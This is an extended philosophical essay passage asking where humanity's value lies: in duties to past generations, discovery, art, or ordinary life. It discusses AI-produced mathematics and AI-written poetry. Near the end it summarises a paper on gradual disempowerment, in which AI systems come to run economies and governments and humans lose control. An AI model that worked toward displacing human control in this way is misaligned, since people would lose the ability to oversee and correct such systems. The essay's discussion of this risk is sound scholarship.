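A stronger claim is that letting humanity end early would wrong past generations. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that this is true even if everyone freely agrees to it, because our forebears gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity and extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

Their later reply to critics, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, states the duty more exactly. When someone makes a great sacrifice beyond duty, reasonably judging that it will enable others to achieve a greater good, those others wrong that person if they fail to promote that good. This account has an advantage over one based on complaints from possible people, because its complainants really existed. It requires only that we can wrong the dead, which most people already believe when they keep a deathbed promise.

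Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it takes to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If a doctor died testing a vaccine that then protected five generations, the benefits of her sacrifice have surely been realised, even if there is no sixth generation. Anyone who says that ending humanity would still waste part of her sacrifice must think that a sixth generation would benefit from being brought into existence to enjoy the vaccine. Finneron-Burns also objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume, without argument, that such benefits exist and matter.

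Her objections seem strongest where the sacrifice was for health or safety. The duty fits unfinished research better, because a scientist who gave her life to a question has not had the result she worked for if nobody went on to answer it. But few people have died for a scientific question compared with the many who have died for their children, their country or their god. Past people's hopes for posterity also conflict. Kaczmarek and Beard can exclude sacrifices for bad causes, since they require a reasonable judgement about a greater good, but that leaves a debt to only some of the dead, for some of their aims. It would be odd if this debt could oblige everyone alive to have children they did not want.

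### The gifted few, and the end of the work

People who think humanity's worth lies in discovery seem to value a few gifted people above everyone else. Finneron-Burns says she will probably make no scientific discoveries and develop no groundbreaking philosophical theory in her remaining forty-odd years, yet Ord includes her when he writes of "our" potential. She says that on such a view, humanity is not really about the individuals who make it up.

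One reply is that discovery depends on many people besides the famous ones. Halley's measurement needed sailors, instrument-makers, and people to grow their food. These people were useful to science, but usefulness is a poor explanation of why anyone's life matters. A better reply is that millions of people can share an understanding that only one of them discovered. But some people die in infancy, and some have disabilities that prevent them from following any science. Their lives matter too, so knowledge cannot be the only good thing in humanity's future.

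The work of discovery might also end. Mathematicians spent more than 350 years looking for a proof of Fermat's last theorem, until Andrew Wiles published one in 1995. Physicists might one day complete a fundamental theory. Hurka's "single-peak" principle makes the problem worse. As Mogensen explains it, the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is the most valuable, and repetitions are worth less and less until they are worth nothing. Unless there are enormously many things left to achieve, a humanity that lasts long enough must run out of new things to achieve.

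Answers may always raise new questions, in which case humanity will leave work unfinished whenever it ends. This is Lenman's challenge again. A natural and good reply is that a later end would at least allow people to find out more, but this reply relies on the value of the additional discoveries and hardly at all on whether anything is left unfinished. Most people who die leave something half done, and their friends seldom think this is the sad part. Leaving a project unfinished matters most when it is close to completion and worth little until then, like a telescope that lacks only its mirror. Some human projects may be like that, but human knowledge as a whole is not, since people already get a great deal from what they know.

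### When a machine makes the discovery

All this assumed that if people do not make the remaining discoveries, nobody will. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. They covered 372 problems, or families of related results, out of about 4,000 that the company had posed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that an average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. One manuscript claimed a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quoted the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that a human who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal".

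Mathematicians have confirmed much less than OpenAI has claimed. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but only some of the manuscripts came with one. Hindustan Times counted 127 formally proved problems, while Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reported 300 results, perhaps because they counted different things. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said the group had confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written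 Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that it had not endorsed them. How independently the model worked is also uncertain. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems from a single prompt as unverified until others can replicate them.

Even a correct proof may add little to mathematicians' understanding. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that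 a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the formal proof did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the formal proof does solve the problem. If he is right, mathematicians had good evidence that the result was true, but the paper did not explain the proof that established it.

### Finding a truth and understanding it

When a mathematician proves a theorem, three things usually happen together: somebody establishes a truth, a human being achieves something, and people come to see why the theorem holds. Because these rarely happened separately, people who praised the growth of knowledge seldom had to say which one they were praising.

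If finding a truth is valuable in itself, then the October release was wonderful, to the extent that the proofs are sound. But the theorems were already true. The release added a file containing their proofs, and it is hard to see what is good in itself about a file that nobody understands. The file may be very useful if it leads to faster computers or better medicines, but that value is instrumental. One could reply that the model itself understands the proofs. Whether it does, and whether science would be worth anything if only machines were left to do it, are questions about AI successors.

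The value of humans making discoveries is more vulnerable. If Hurka's single-peak principle is right and a machine's proof counts as the first, a mathematician who later proves the same theorem independently achieves little or nothing. The highest achievements might still lie ahead, as Parfit's idealists hoped, but humans would not achieve them. The mathematician Vamsi Pritham Pingali told The Indian Express (*As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*) that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes", leaving young researchers little time to adapt.

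One might call the model's discoveries indirect human achievements, like those made with a telescope, because humans built the model, trained it on human mathematics and chose its questions. That may be enough for a project like Halley's, since he wanted to know how far away the Sun was and would surely have accepted a better instrument. But an astronomer with a telescope still has to work out what the images mean, and someone who types in a question and receives a hundred pages of proof has done much less. The single-peak principle also seems too strict about repetition. A student who works out for herself a theorem known to the Greeks has achieved something real, even though she adds nothing to the record of human discovery.

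Many mathematicians say they value understanding most. *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) had already described human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. William Thurston, also a Fields medallist, said much the same in 1994. He thought the arguments over an early computer proof had less to do with doubts about its correctness than with a desire for human understanding. The view is therefore not just a reaction to losing the race with AI, though one might suspect that because mathematicians have given their greatest prizes for proving theorems.

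Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, doubts that the medallists' objections will hold up over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding changes. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret a machine's work, as it sometimes does with human work. This is a fair point about who has to understand a proof, but it doesn't help if nobody gets round to interpreting the work, and a model that can produce 722 manuscripts in weeks can easily outpace its readers.

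Valuing understanding has two advantages over valuing discovery. Each generation has to acquire understanding afresh, even of proofs already on record, so there is still reason to keep it going after the last theorem is proved. And understanding is available to everyone who works through a proof, not only to the first person to find it. But if it matters that the thousandth generation understands what the tenth already did, this is more plausibly because seeing why something is true is a good thing in the life of the person who sees it than because it adds to humanity's record of achievement. If so, the value of knowledge depends much more on ordinary people's lives than Parfit's talk of the highest achievements suggests.

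Truth and understanding are also unusually easy to separate in mathematics, because a computer can certify a proof that nobody understands. They are harder to separate in ethics, where Parfit expected the most progress. If a reliable machine reported that a common practice was wrong, people might have good reason to stop. But until they understood why it was wrong, they would only be following good advice, and moral progress surely requires more than that.

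## Does it lie in art and culture?

In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), the narrator, Lionel Verney, says farewell to everything that plague is ending. He begins with parliaments, kings and generals, then navigation, ballooning and heavy machinery. Eloquence, poetry, philosophy, architecture, sculpture, painting, music and the theatre follow. "Man may laugh no more", he writes, adding that listing what has been lost shows how great humanity was.

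Most of the objects on the list are still there. Earlier in the same chapter, Verney reports that the survivors have more pictures, statues and libraries than they could ever use, and that poor people have begun to walk into the palaces. So he can't be mourning the objects themselves. Soon there will be nobody left to make art or appreciate it. In the previous volume of *The Last Man*, he complains that reading has become futile and writing "vanity indeed", and he compares the earth to "an empty stage".

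Verney's farewell suggests that humanity matters because it makes, keeps and appreciates works of beauty and meaning. Art and science are both among Sidgwick's ideal goods, but an early extinction would affect them differently. Scientific truths would remain for other intelligent species to discover, but the novels people hadn't yet written would almost certainly never exist, however many other minds there are in the universe. If humanity had died out in 1600, for example, another species could still have discovered calculus, as Newton and Leibniz each did independently, but nobody would have written *Emma*.

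### Beauty that nobody sees

Whether the art in museums would still have value after humanity is gone depends on whether beauty has value when no one can contemplate it, a question on which Sidgwick and his former student G. E. Moore disagreed. Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that no one would think it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He thought that people who call beauty objective mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists without any mind. He accepted that an artist may work without thinking about who will see the result, but concluded that beauty is worth pursuing only so far as it contributes to people's happiness or to the excellence of their lives.

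Moore quotes this passage in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), and replies that he does consider it rational. He asks readers to imagine a world containing whatever they most admire on earth, such as mountains, sunsets and the sea, all in perfect proportion, and then the ugliest possible world, a single heap of filth. They are to suppose that no human being has ever seen or ever could see either world. Moore thinks it is still better that the beautiful one exists, and that if we could do nothing more valuable, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

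But anyone who pictures the two worlds is already looking at them. The filth disgusts us because we imagine smelling it. Someone who managed to leave out every observer might find little reason to prefer either world.

A case closer to Shelley's novel may help Moore more. Suppose that Verney, alone in Rome and sure that no one else will ever see its statues, smashes them for fun. Most people would think this was wrong. But they might think so because he was insulting the dead sculptors, or because they cannot quite believe that no visitor will ever come. In the novel, Verney wonders what newcomers to the earth would make of the relics. The case therefore gives Moore only limited support.

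In "The Ideal", the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore concedes that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" beside that of the consciousness of beauty. He argues that the most valuable things we know of are affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. Enjoyment in his sense requires someone to perceive what is beautiful in an object and respond with a fitting emotion. A listener who hears every note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, but not how the notes form melodies and harmonies, misses its beauty even if he feels the right emotion.

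Whether Sidgwick or Moore was right makes little difference to how much value extinction would destroy. A museum without visitors is worth nothing on Sidgwick's view, while on Moore's it keeps a tiny fraction of its value until the building collapses. On both views, nearly all of the loss comes from losing the people who make art and their audiences.

Art lovers who give unseen beauty more weight than Moore did risk weakening the case for humanity's survival. If humanity disappeared, most of the beauty that nobody saw would be natural. Forests would spread over quarries and car parks, and the world might well become more beautiful.

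Moore thought the purpose of every duty was to ensure that as much affection and aesthetic enjoyment as possible exists at some time. If we simply add up the enjoyment, this leads to a version of the repugnant conclusion, in which enough people who mildly enjoy their wallpaper would create more value than everyone who has ever been overwhelmed by Bach.

### Is art good because it is good for people?

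If art needs an audience, it may seem that art is good only because it benefits the audience. The more general view is welfarism, which Bramble's *On Susan Wolf's "Good-For-Nothings"* defines as the claim that something is good if and only if it is good for some being or beings. Susan Wolf argued against it in "Good-For-Nothings", her presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, using great works of art, literature, music and philosophy as examples.

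One of Wolf's arguments starts from how much good art there is. If a particular fine novel had never existed, its readers would have read other fine novels and been no worse off. The novel may have given its author something to do, and perhaps a career, but in one sense it was good for nobody else, even though it is a fine novel. Wolf also argues that reading *Middlemarch* is good for people because *Middlemarch* is a good book, so the book's goodness can't just consist in that benefit.

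Bramble rejects both arguments, along with a third. The first does look vulnerable, because a welfarist can say that a novel benefits its readers even if another would have benefited them as much, just as lunch at one café nourishes someone who could have eaten next door. The second is harder to answer, because part of the benefit of reading a great novel seems to be paying attention to something that deserves it.

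If Wolf is right, the loss of future art could be bad even though no one would be worse off, so a further-loss theorist could regret the unwritten novels without counting the welfare of people who never exist. But the abundance of good art also weakens this regret. Nobody could read all the good books that already exist, and people in the year 3000 could live very well with only the art of earlier centuries. Wolf's view doesn't commit her to Moore's, because a novel can be worth reading on its own merits even if its value is realized only when someone reads it.

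### Works, makers and traditions

"Art" can mean finished works, the practice of making them, or the traditions that change as people hand them on. These usually exist together, but extinction would affect them differently.

Someone who cared only about finished works would have a reason to seal the best paintings, books and scores in a dry salt mine, but little reason to want more generations of people. Extinction would prevent new works, but anyone who minds that must think the world needs more masterpieces than it has, and Wolf's point about abundance makes that less obvious.

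Making things can be valuable even when nothing remains at the end. Tibetan monks spend days building a mandala out of coloured sand and then sweep it up. Children make drawings that their parents later throw away. A future without new masterpieces could still be full of this kind of activity, and extinction would end it. But the activity doesn't depend on a continuous history, since people could still paint and sing in Frick's case of separate generations, each ignorant of the others.

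Those generations would lack tradition. At Ise in Japan, carpenters have rebuilt the main shrines every twenty years or so, with some interruptions, for more than a thousand years, using new timber and an old craft. Folk ballads are tied even more loosely to any original. Singers forget verses, borrow tunes and move the story to a river their listeners know, so there may be no correct version to store in the salt mine.

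This complicates Cohen's conservatism. We preserve a painting mainly by protecting it from change, but a tradition that nobody may change is already ceasing to be a living one. So someone who wants to conserve human culture must accept that its later forms may be unrecognisable, and must decide which changes continue a tradition and which destroy it. Mogensen met the same difficulty when he tried to say which descendants would count as human.

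Of the three, traditions seem to matter most to whether humanity should last. They depend on people learning from other people, so they can't outlast us as stored records. Later beings who found our recordings could only revive a dead tradition. Traditions are also less likely than discoveries to run out, since nobody thinks that staging *Hamlet* last year made it pointless to stage it again this year.

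Still, traditions die out all the time while humanity carries on, and some deserve to. Italian opera once relied on singers who had been castrated as boys, and hardly anyone wants that art back, however beautiful the voices were. A tradition's value also seems to depend on people wanting to keep it going. If the young find their grandparents' songs dull, it would be wrong to make them sing them. Extinction is different because it ends every tradition at once, including those that people love and would have gone on changing.

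### When a machine writes the poem

AI can now produce a poem, a picture or a song in seconds, and several experiments have tested whether people can tell its work from a human's. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) showed ten poems to each of 1,634 people. Five were by a well-known poet, such as Chaucer, Emily Dickinson or Sylvia Plath, and five were GPT-3.5's imitations of that poet. Participants guessed correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as beauty and rhythm. They rated poems lower when told that AI had written them, but overall they rated the AI's poems above the poets'.

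Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for a machine's incoherence. Few of their participants read much poetry, but *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) included trained readers. AI models and writers from American graduate writing programmes imitated 50 prize-winning authors, and 159 readers, some of them trained writers, compared the passages without knowing which was which. The trained readers strongly preferred the human imitations when the models had only instructions and examples to work from. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, these readers preferred the model's passages, both as imitation and as writing.

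A label saying who wrote a passage also affects how readers judge it. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells one trivial incident on a Paris bus in 99 ways. In *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave 556 people passages by Queneau alongside versions by GPT-4, with true labels, false labels or none. The participants showed a bias of 13.7 percentage points towards whichever passage was labelled as human, and 13 AI models given the same task showed a bias of 34.3 points.

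These results count against the view that human art is valuable because of some quality on the page that no machine can reproduce. At least in short passages, most readers can't detect such a quality, and they sometimes prefer the imitation. The results on labels also suggest that some of people's stated preference for human work is prejudice. The AI models' larger bias presumably came from human writing or later training, so it isn't evidence of a real difference in value.

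But the experiments can't show that a machine's poem is worth as much as a person's. In 1937 the leading expert on Vermeer declared a forgery by Han van Meegeren to be one of Vermeer's finest paintings. His mistake showed that the forgery was skilful, but it still wasn't a Vermeer. If part of a work's value lies in its relation to the person who made it, as part of the Sphinx's does, then a blind comparison leaves out the part in dispute. Readers may be reasonable to judge a poem differently when its label changes, because the label affects what they believe about that relation.

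Moore's discussion of appreciation helps to separate reasonable concern about who made a work from prejudice. Moore thought that admiration is worth less when it rests on a false belief about its object, even if the experience is exactly the same. Suppose a reader is moved by an elegy because she believes a man wrote it for his dead daughter, but a model produced it on request. Her taste may be sound, but she is wrong about a fact, and on Moore's view that makes her experience less valuable. If she had taken the mourner to be an invented character, as readers of novels do, she would have made no mistake, and the poem's origin would matter much less. On this account, people have better reason to care who wrote a love letter or a memoir than who designed a curtain pattern.

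The experiments also tested single passages, mostly imitations. The machines in the second study wrote best after training on everything an author had published, so their best work depended on the author's. Success at imitation is poor evidence that machines can begin a tradition of their own, though these results don't prove that they never can.

For people who value the practice of making art, good machine art is not in itself a loss. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and people still play chess. But most people who write, draw or compose well spent years learning how, often hoping to earn a living from it, and fewer will do so if nobody pays for the result. A tradition could fade this way even if audiences had more to enjoy than ever.

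### A cultured minority?

Someone might object that all this serves the tastes of a few. Verney's list is open to this objection, since he says farewell to Corinthian columns and gilded coronets. For the poor man who wanders into a palace, even the furniture is "an unknown world". Most people who have ever lived could not read. If humanity's worth lay in its art galleries, their lives would seem to have contributed very little to it.

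The usual reply is that every known society has song, story and decoration. The evidence is good at least for song, since *Universality and diversity in human song* (Mehr et al., 2019) looked for evidence of music in 315 societies and found it in all of them. People with few possessions still carve patterns on their tools and tell stories at night. Verney, too, includes "the low buffoon" alongside the tragedians.

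But not everyone who holds the artistic conception can give this reply. A perfectionist who ranks futures by their greatest achievements can agree that everybody sings and still care only about composers like Schubert. The reply works for those who value making art, appreciating it or carrying on a tradition, since people everywhere do these things. Even then, it shows only that every society has art, not that art is the main good in every life.

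If we count the songs everyone sings as art, the value of art is also harder to separate from the occasions on which people make it. When someone sings a lullaby to get a particular child to sleep, a better singer or a better song would usually be no improvement.

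## Does it lie in ordinary human life?

Some people think humanity's future is worth having because of the goods of ordinary life, such as friendship, family, work, play, jokes, shared meals and singing children to sleep. They welcome discoveries and masterpieces, but think a future could be good without them and would be bleak if it contained nothing else.

### How everyday life came to matter

Philosophers have not always valued everyday life so highly. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor traced the change in *Sources of the Self* (1989). He used "ordinary life" to mean production and reproduction, which included work, making the things people need, marriage and the family. Aristotle considered all this necessary but inferior. It kept people alive so that some could live well, by contemplating the order of the world or taking part in politics as citizens.

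Taylor thinks the Reformation did most to overturn that ranking. The medieval Church had honoured the celibate life of monks and nuns above marriage and a trade. Protestant reformers denied that there were such higher callings, and Puritan preachers taught that a shepherd minding his sheep could please God as much as a judge giving sentence. The bishop Joseph Hall wrote that "God loveth adverbs", meaning that God cared how well people did a thing and not how grand it was. Many later thinkers dropped the theology but kept the respect for work and family. Taylor calls this development the affirmation of ordinary life.

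A history of how people came to hold a view doesn't show that the view is right, and Aristotle could reply that people had lowered their standards. But his ranking was easier to accept in a city where slaves and women did the work that left citizens free to think. Taylor's category is also narrower than the one at issue here, since it centres on work and the household, while ours includes friendship, which Aristotle himself prized. The modern view takes from the reformers the idea that everyday goods are not mere support for something higher.

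### Activities that nobody can complete

Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, distinguishes two kinds of activity in *Midlife* (2017). Telic activities (from the Greek *telos*, or end), such as driving home or writing a report, aim at a final state that completes them. Atelic activities, such as going for a walk with no destination or spending an evening with friends, have no such final state, so people can stop doing them but can't finish them. Setiya was writing about middle-aged people whose lives consist mostly of projects. Success ends each project, so the satisfaction is always either in the future or in the past. He advises them to find more value in the process.

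Ordinary life includes many telic activities, such as cooking dinner, but they are usually part of something atelic, such as being a family. This gives the ordinary-life view an advantage over the view that discovery matters most, because mathematicians might one day run out of important theorems to prove, while friendship can't be completed. Bernard Williams argued that a person who lived for ever would eventually find life tedious. He didn't say the same about the human species, and an obvious reason not to is that new people keep being born who have never seen snow, fallen in love or heard the old jokes.

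If humanity ended next year, it would leave many proofs unfinished, but not friendship, which doesn't aim at completion. Setiya's distinction therefore helps to explain how ordinary life could remain worthwhile for as long as there are people, but not why there should be more people. A totalist can say that their happiness would add to the world's welfare. Those who aren't convinced that adding happy people makes the world better need a different answer, and Samuel Scheffler has tried to find one in the attitudes of people who are already alive.

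### The asteroid and the infertile world

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's own death. He asks us to suppose that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He predicts that most people would be horrified, above all because everyone they loved would be killed. He thinks few would be indifferent because they wouldn't be there to see it, or would calculate whether the end of all cruelty made up for the end of all joy.

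They would also lose interest in much of what they were doing. Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only briefly if the asteroid were coming. Everyone else's death would make the work seem pointless in a way that researchers' own deaths don't, since they work cheerfully today on cures they may not live to see.

In Scheffler's second scenario, humanity dies out without anyone dying early. It comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no child has been born for more than twenty-five years and the human race is slowly dying of old age. People become so apathetic that the British government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex, in case fertility returns. The narrator keeps trying to enjoy books, wine and nature but mostly fails. Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail,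 but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to engage in them and become emotionally detached from them.

Scheffler concludes from this that, in one respect, the arrival of strangers who don't yet exist matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead before very long, and no government treats this as an emergency. In the infertile world nobody dies any sooner, yet people regard their situation as a catastrophe. He means that our confidence that things matter depends more on those strangers than on our own survival, not that people are generally more eager to protect posterity than themselves.

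The last generation's distress might be selfish, since they would have nobody to look after them. Scheffler replies by imagining that they have well-programmed robot carers, and finds it incredible that they would then face the end of humanity as calmly as people now face their own deaths. The distress might instead come from shock, because most people in the novel grew up expecting humanity to last. Scheffler thinks people who had always known they were the last generation would have lacked confidence from the start. He may be right, but this is another guess, offered in support of his original one.

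To test how strong the concern is, Scheffler offers a choice between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only person left on Earth. He would choose to die sooner without hesitation, though he admits this is mainly because he sees little worth living for in a world without other people. Niko Kolodny, who edited the lectures, suggested a version in which humanity lasts until you die at a ripe old age and then perishes with you. Anyone who would still give up years of life to prevent that cannot be doing it from fear of being alone, but it is much less obvious that most people would make that choice.

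Avram Hiller argues in *Valuing the "afterlife"* that Scheffler's comparison between the two catastrophes is fallacious. It is uneven in that it compares people who die, many after long lives, with people who never live at all. A fairer contrast might be between a world where everyone now alive dies this year, leaving robots to raise a new generation from frozen embryos, and a world where everyone lives to old age and nobody follows. Many people would surely dread the first at least as much. Scheffler could accept this and keep his narrower point that we still care about things when we know we will die at the usual age, but might not if we knew we were the last.

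### Would people really lose heart?

The lectures appeared in 2013 as a book, *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies by several philosophers. Susan Wolf questioned whether people would be right to despair. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she accepted that the news would be disorienting at first, but saw no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it". They could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". Wolf and Scheffler discuss Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own death, but Wolf thinks he should do his homework anyway.

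Harry Frankfurt thought some activities would survive. According to the study questions on his reply in Oxford University Press' *How the Afterlife Matters*, he held that people value music, friendship and creative work partly for their own sake, and that painters and novelists could go on finding their work important. He also expected people to respond in different ways, and suspected that our wish for the species to continue may be little more than a product of natural selection. That suspicion does little to weaken Scheffler's view, because parents' love for their children also has an evolutionary explanation and is still love.

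Scheffler himself says that such predictions are of doubtful reliability and can't be verified. His main evidence comes from a novelist's imagination. Schubert and colleagues' question about sterility doesn't help much, because it was about how bad an outcome would be, not whether people would still enjoy everyday things like dinner. Communities that expected the world to end soon, including many early Christians, still fed the poor. But they believed in a life after death, and Scheffler thinks that belief might protect people's sense that things matter.

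Perhaps the closest real case is the end of a way of life. Plenty Coups, the last great war chief of the Crow, told his biographer that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened". That sounds like Scheffler's apathy. Yet Plenty Coups farmed, travelled to Washington to defend Crow land and urged the young to get an education. This looks more like Wolf's recovery, except that he had a younger generation of Crow to work for.

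The important question for the ordinary-life view is which goods would be spoiled. Scheffler exempts relief from severe pain and, more tentatively, friendship, which might even become more important as a comfort. But he points out that friends usually talk about things and do things together, and those things might lose their appeal. The philosopher Mark Johnston, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, allows that the demoralisation might reach even simple pleasures that don't point beyond themselves. By contrast, Gray (2017) argues in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling* that value and meaning might survive both scenarios.

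If Wolf, Frankfurt and Gray are right, ordinary life would keep more of its value in the face of extinction than Scheffler supposes, and the living would have less need of successors in order to enjoy it. So it would be a mistake to rest the case for humanity's future on his conjecture. People can think that a meal with old friends would be just as good on the eve of extinction and still be sorry that nobody will have such meals again.

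### Four reasons to care about later generations

In his later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler explains that regret more directly. He argues that people have reasons to care about posterity besides the moral duty that utilitarians emphasise. In her review, also titled *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Greaves sets out four kinds of reason.

Reasons of interest come from the conjecture, since many of our activities are worth more if humanity survives. People who love humanity have reasons of love, since its destruction would distress them, as would the loss of anyone they loved. Reasons of valuation come from everything else we value that would disappear with humanity. Scheffler's examples are mostly everyday ones, such as family celebrations, intimate friendships, jokes and small kindnesses. Scheffler also thinks there are reasons of reciprocity, because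 future people depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for the value of our own lives.

Reciprocity seems the weakest of the four reasons. People who exchange favours each do something, whereas future people benefit us merely because they are going to exist. If reasons of interest mean that posterity should exist because it makes our own lives better, Greaves finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give them much weight. Quadrillions of people's chance to live is at stake, and we would be thinking about how we feel while doing chores. Scheffler denies that he means this and says we have an interest in later people's survival partly because they already matter to us. But then, as Greaves points out, reasons of interest add little to the other reasons.

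Greaves also objects that reasons of love and valuation show only what people care about, not what they ought to care about. Someone who asks why future generations matter may next ask why it matters whether beautiful singing continues after we are gone. The objection is fair, but every account of value stops somewhere, and a utilitarian has little more to say when asked why happiness is good. Greaves suspects that love and valuation are just how decent people respond to the broadly utilitarian fact that future lives would be good. That can't be quite right, because a person who values family celebrations may want them to continue without wanting as many as possible. In that respect, Scheffler's view is closer to Frick's.

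Reasons of valuation suit the ordinary-life view best. They don't rely on a prediction about despair, and they apply to goods that were never going to be finished. They also depend on the celebrations being good. Scheffler writes, in a passage Fanciullo quotes, that we want future generations "to survive under conditions conducive to their flourishing", not merely to survive.

### Cruelty, boredom and standing still

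Homes are also where much violence happens. Work is often dull, neighbours can be spiteful, and for much of history the comforts of family life depended on women who had little choice about providing them. Anyone who praises ordinary life is therefore praising only parts of it. Defenders of science are selective too, since they rarely mention inventions such as nerve gas. It is harder to say whether the good parts of ordinary life outweigh the bad in most lives. The international survey in which most people called themselves happy is relevant, despite the doubts about such reports, because hardly any of those people can have been great scientists or artists.

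Another objection is that the view's standard for a good future is too low. A farming village might stay the same for a million years. Its people would marry, quarrel, dance and tell the same stories, but never discover or attempt anything new. Bostrom would count such permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares only about the goods of ordinary life seems to have no reason to object to it.

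Part of the reply is that most actual lives contain no great achievements. Finneron-Burns doesn't expect to make a great discovery or sing at the Royal Opera House in the decades she has left, but no one would conclude that those decades are not worth having. If such a life can be well worth living, it is hard to see why a billion of them together should be worthless.

Even so, something would be lost if humanity stood still. For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up. Parents in the unchanging village would go on burying their children for a million years, and they would badly want a doctor who knew more than the last one. Taylor noticed that the same period that came to honour work and family also came to think, with Francis Bacon, that science should relieve the human condition. Love of ordinary life therefore gives people strong reasons to want progress in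 medicine, and in justice as well, since a marriage is better when both partners can leave it. But that love gives them no reason to want progress after those problems are solved. Whether that is a fault depends on whether people could become something much better than they are now, a possibility that someone who loves village life may never have considered.

### Comfortable, and no longer in charge

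In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their affairs without any AI system rebelling. Firms and governments replace people with AI because it does a particular job better or more cheaply, and each replacement may be sensible. But economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that draws its revenue from automated firms and its security from automated weapons has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losing influence in one area also makes influence elsewhere harder to keep, because wealth can buy both laws and persuasion. The paper warns that the loss of control could become permanent, and that people might be unable to meet even their basic needs.

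Suppose the process stops short of that. Everyone has a pleasant home, good food and excellent medical care. AI systems run the economy and the government competently, and nothing any human says or votes for affects either. People still fall in love, cook for their friends and laugh with their families. On the ordinary-life view, is anything valuable missing?

Most people in history had no say in who ruled them. Medieval peasants still had weddings and friendships, and if those made their lives worth living, they would also make life worth living for people ruled by a machine. On this view, the comfortable world is far better than extinction. That conclusion seems right, and people who care mainly about human achievement would find it harder to reach.

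Work would change most. The labour that Puritan preachers dignified met a real need, but in the comfortable world people's only reason to bake or build would be that they liked it. Bostrom has asked how people might live well without necessary work, and Scheffler's remarks about games suggest why it could be difficult. Scheffler thinks people enjoy a game like Monopoly partly because it is a relief to care, for an hour, about something that doesn't really matter. That relief may depend on there being things outside the game that do matter, so some people might lose it if all work became a kind of hobby.

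Greaves doubts that it is healthy to want to be needed. She may be right about wanting the world to need us, but being needed by particular people is harder to give up. A child who wants her father to read her a story wants him, even if someone else would read it better. An AI system can replace him as an accountant without replacing him as a father, and the same is true of friends. But this holds only as long as people prefer each other's company. An AI companion that is never tired, cross or busy would be tempting, and if most people came to prefer one, the comfortable world would lose some of the goods that were supposed to make it tolerable.

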